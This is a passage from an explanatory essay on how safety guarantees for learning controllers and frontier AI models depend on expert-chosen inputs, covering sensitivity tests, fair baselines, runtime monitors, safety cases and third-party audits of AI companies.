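| Starting set | A controller that already works | Test it beforehand under the same conditions | The first trial may be unsafe |
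| Safety threshold, h | An engineer's view of acceptable performance | Ask people who know the machine whether every result above it is harmless | The program can respect it and still damage the machine |
| Error rate, δ | A decision about acceptable risk | Compare it with the cost of a failure; it cannot be true or false | People accept more risk than they should |

An engineer might check the starting set in an afternoon, but nobody has a practical way to check the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can yet ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on such a bound. The register also allows a quick comparison with LoSBO, the alternative that relies on a slope limit. LoSBO's safety does not depend on the kernel, the norm bound or the error rate, so only four of the register's seven rows remain.

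Researchers can easily overlook that a number affects safety. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) calls the slope bound "an additional tuning parameter" in practical applications. People normally adjust tuning parameters to improve performance, but doing that with this one could invalidate the guarantee. A register would list the bound as an assumption, but a register shows only that an input is doubtful, not how much harm an error in it would do.

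### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity test measures how much harm a wrong input does. Researchers set one input to several plausible values, keep everything else fixed, run the system many times at each value, and record the violations and the performance. For example, Fiedler and colleagues counted SafeOpt's unsafe runs with the correct norm and then with one that was too low.

Sometimes a calculation is enough to show how much a guarantee depends on an expert's choice. In SafeOpt's formula for β, which sets the width of its safety band, the norm bound B is added directly, while the error rate δ appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. If B is 10, the noise bound R is 1, the information term γ is 5 and δ is 1%, β is about 14.6. Making δ a hundred times lower raises β to only about 15.5, while doubling B instead raises it to about 24.6. People are most likely to quote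 the error rate, but in this example it affects the program's caution far less than the norm bound, which nobody knows how to check.

Sensitivity tests are also useful where there is no theorem. *Bot Mutiny's METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation under one method but not for uncertainty about which method to use, which here extended the range mostly downwards.

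Changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a shield leaves a car 3 metres to spare, and worn brakes and a slow sensor each use up 2 metres. Either fault alone leaves 1 metre, so both inputs look harmless when tested separately, but together they cause a collision. The number of experiments needed to test every combination grows quickly. With seven inputs and three values for each, changing one at a time takes 15 experiments, while testing all the combinations takes 2,187. People must also choose the range of plausible values, and a range that is too narrow will make any system look robust.

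### Giving every method the same knowledge

When researchers report that a new method is safer than others, the reason may be that they gave it more expert knowledge. An equal-knowledge comparison gives every method the same models, fallback controllers and safety rules. It also includes the expert's controller without any learning.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compares several ways for a learner to use advice from an existing controller. Every learner uses the same underlying algorithm and the same procedure for tuning its settings. The comparison also includes a learner without the controller and the controller without a learner, to show what each achieves alone. The controller's own result matters most in a task such as controlling four connected tanks, where the hand-tuned controller is already close to the best possible and a learner that did well might be adding almost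 nothing.

*SEVI* (2026), which concerns robots that learn in the real world, gives equal knowledge to some of the methods it compares. Three versions share one recovery controller, which takes over when an action looks too risky. They differ only in how they judge the risk, so differences in their results reflect how well they judge it. Other baselines have no recovery controller, so comparisons with them also include the benefit of the controller itself. Oh and colleagues' comparison of safety filters had the same limitation, because only the filtered learner had a trained fallback policy and a simulated look-ahead.

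Tuning is another form of expert input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says researchers should tune a baseline with at least as much care and computing power as their own method, and state how much they used. It recommends a series of baselines, starting with simple engineering rules.

Equal treatment isn't always possible. Some learners can't use equations of motion, so the fair comparison may be with a conventional controller that can. Equal tuning budgets can also be unfair, because the same number of trials covers a smaller share of the possible combinations when a method has more settings. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* lists its equal budget as a caveat.

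### Building the model twice

De Millo and colleagues argued that a match between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people derived the two independently. The same reasoning applies to world models. In an independent rebuild, a second team receives the informal requirements and raw evidence, but not the first team's model. It writes its own model and specification, and both teams then check the design against both versions.

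Suppose two teams study the records of a heated tank that must stay below 50°C. The first team concludes that the tank warms by at most 2 degrees per minute, and the second that it can warm by 3. When they compare notes, they find that the first team had assumed a full tank. No proof based on the first team's model would have revealed that assumption.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR similarly made its own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic instead of only reviewing the company's. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there and held about fifteen interviews. But their main measurement used Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, so a flaw in the index could have skewed both estimates. METR reached a lower estimate when it included other developers' models, and said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less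 tuned to benchmarks than others.

Having a second team rebuild a guarantee is a weaker check when the two teams share sources and training. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of overlooking a hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the same textbook misleads both teams into overlooking it, their errors are otherwise independent, and each team's total chance of error is still 10%, the chance that both overlook it is about 5.3%. Two teams may also disagree about values instead of facts. One might count any contact with a moving robot arm as harm, while the other permits gentle contact. The rebuild then reveals the choice but doesn't show which option is right.

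### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a system's safety argument is valid only while its predictions about the system and its surroundings hold. They want monitors to detect early signs of trouble, because accident statistics arrive too late. For each assumption, engineers choose what to measure, a limit, and a response if the measurement crosses that limit.

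Monitoring works best when the assumption is precise. Li and colleagues cite a controller whose safety proof holds as long as no more than a stated number of sensor readings are lost in any period of a stated length. If the limit is two in any ten readings, the machine can count the losses and switch to a fallback at the third. The developer of one of the drones in the Dearstyne trial had a harder assumption to monitor, which was that conditions resemble the training data. The proposed monitor measures how far each new observation is from the training data, relative to the data's normal spread. If training winds averaged 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, a wind of 13 would be four standard deviations away and could trigger an alarm.

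An expert must also choose the limit that triggers the alarm. If it is too strict, operators may start to ignore the warnings, and if it is too loose, the warning may come after the accident. A monitor cannot measure some inputs directly. For example, SafeOpt's norm depends partly on settings that the machine must never try, so a monitor could at best detect that the assumed norm was too low, and perhaps only after an unsafe trial.

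### Setting the pass mark first

People who see a result before choosing the pass mark can usually find a reason why the result is good enough. To prevent this, a developer can record the test, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the consequence of each outcome before testing begins. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing any one of five independent tests. If the developer chooses which test counts after seeing all five results, instead of naming one in advance, the system's chance of passing rises from 10% to 41%.

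*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how a study of network control can report its tuning and testing. In the example, the researchers tune every algorithm in 30 runs, fix the settings, and then report results on five held-back traffic patterns. This lets readers see that nobody adjusted the algorithms to suit the final test.

Because a threshold chosen early can turn out to be a bad one, it is better to allow changes and report the result under both the old and new thresholds than to ban changes. Anthropic's August risk report partly does this, with a section on changes to its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A threshold can also encourage people to report only whether a result is above or below it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe Anthropic's speed-up as roughly twofold than as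 less than twofold.

### Safety cases with recorded doubts

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case starts with a general claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In Bragg and Habli's outline for a reinforcement learner, the smaller claims are that the system is safe as it stands, that it can change its behaviour safely as it learns, and that if it cannot, it can move safely into a safe state. The outline also requires developers to define "acceptably safe" and to say whose values the definition reflects.

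The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends three rounds of criticism. The team first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for flaws, and finally outsiders do. The team revises the argument after each round and records any doubts it could not resolve. To support the last round, the paper cites an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

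Barrett and colleagues also tried to measure confidence in part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. To be 99.9% confident, they would need about 99.99% confidence in each. They doubt that people can justify such figures for claims about the future, although separate arguments for the same conclusion might help.

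To make the estimates reproducible, the researchers prompted 50 copies of an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer as different experts and revise their answers over several rounds. The copies gave most of the doubts a 62–73% chance of being justified, and the answers varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure. But this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

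Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that too many safety cases for frontier AI consider only whether tests found problems in a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. Such a case would record experts' choices as they make them, rather than reconstruct them afterwards.

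### Can "how much" be a single number?

It is tempting to ask for a percentage, such as "80% of this system's safety comes from experts". One way to calculate it is to remove each expert input and count the extra violations. Suppose a robot's safety filter uses a fallback manoeuvre and a simulator, and tests give these results:

| Fallback manoeuvre | Simulator | Violations per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
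| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 18 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| No | No | 20 |

If the researchers remove the simulator first, violations rise by 18, and removing the fallback then adds only 2, so the fallback appears to provide 10% of the safety. If they remove the fallback first, violations rise by 20 and removing the simulator adds nothing, so the fallback appears to provide all of it. The share depends on the order because the two inputs work only together.

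Researchers can average each input's effect over every possible order of the inputs, which game theorists call the Shapley value. In this example, the fallback gets 55% of the credit and the simulator 45%. Seven inputs have 5,040 possible orders, but researchers need to test only 128 combinations. The average divides credit fairly, but it does not predict what will happen if one input is wrong. If the fallback fails, violations rise by 20 per 100 runs, not by the 11 that the average credits to it.

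Researchers must also define what it means to "remove" an input. SafeOpt cannot run without a value for β, so if they remove the norm bound, they must choose a value another way. They will find many violations if they choose 2, but with 1,000 the program will probably never leave its starting set and so find no violations. Removing the safety threshold makes the test meaningless, because nothing then defines a violation. The test is also unhelpful for a theorem, because if the proof needs five assumptions, losing any one removes the guarantee, so the guarantee depends entirely on each of them.

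A short profile of a guarantee's inputs is more useful than a percentage. For each input, it would give the source, the best available check, and the number of violations when the input is wrong by a plausible amount. Readers could then see, for example, that a guarantee depends heavily on two numbers, one measured and one guessed.

### Assumptions nobody has thought of

A register of assumptions cannot include one that nobody has noticed, so a register that looks complete is not evidence of safety. For example, an early-warning station once mistook the moon for a missile attack. Its designers would not have listed the assumption that the moon could not trigger an alarm.

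The 14 subject labels from the survey by Li and colleagues would make a reasonable checklist for finding missing assumptions, since reviewers should question an empty row for human behaviour or timing. Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one finds ten assumptions, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's assumptions. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the assumptions, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 14 between them, so about six are still missing. The method treats all assumptions as equally easy to find, but everybody overlooks some of them, so the true number is probably higher.

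### When the register becomes paperwork

Safety engineers have long worried that safety cases can turn into bureaucratic exercises that approve whatever the developer wanted to do. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They also mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

A register is less likely to become mere paperwork if its entries have consequences. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors attach explicit assumptions to their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that relied on a model having no internet access would expire when the developer connected it. They also recommend a body to supervise auditors, because they think audits could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

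There is little evidence that these methods prevent accidents. The trial by Dearstyne and colleagues involved three projects, two of them run by co-authors, and Barrett and colleagues analysed a small part of one argument. Neither study measured whether a system became safer. The case for registers is more modest, that outsiders can dispute only what they can see. That justifies a short register of the inputs that could change the conclusion, but perhaps not one with hundreds of rows.

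### Evidence that companies keep private

A company may know exactly which choices its conclusion depends on and still not publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead offers outside evaluators deep access, and has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues agree that some details should stay confidential, and compare this arrangement to financial auditing, in which outsiders rely on an expert who has seen the private accounts.

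Readers can still learn how much information is missing. For its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. A register could similarly omit a confidential value but still list the kind of input, who had checked it, and whether the conclusion would change without it.

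This makes the reader depend on the evaluator, so the terms of access matter. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR took no payment for the longer assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to show how far an auditor has had to take a company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level.
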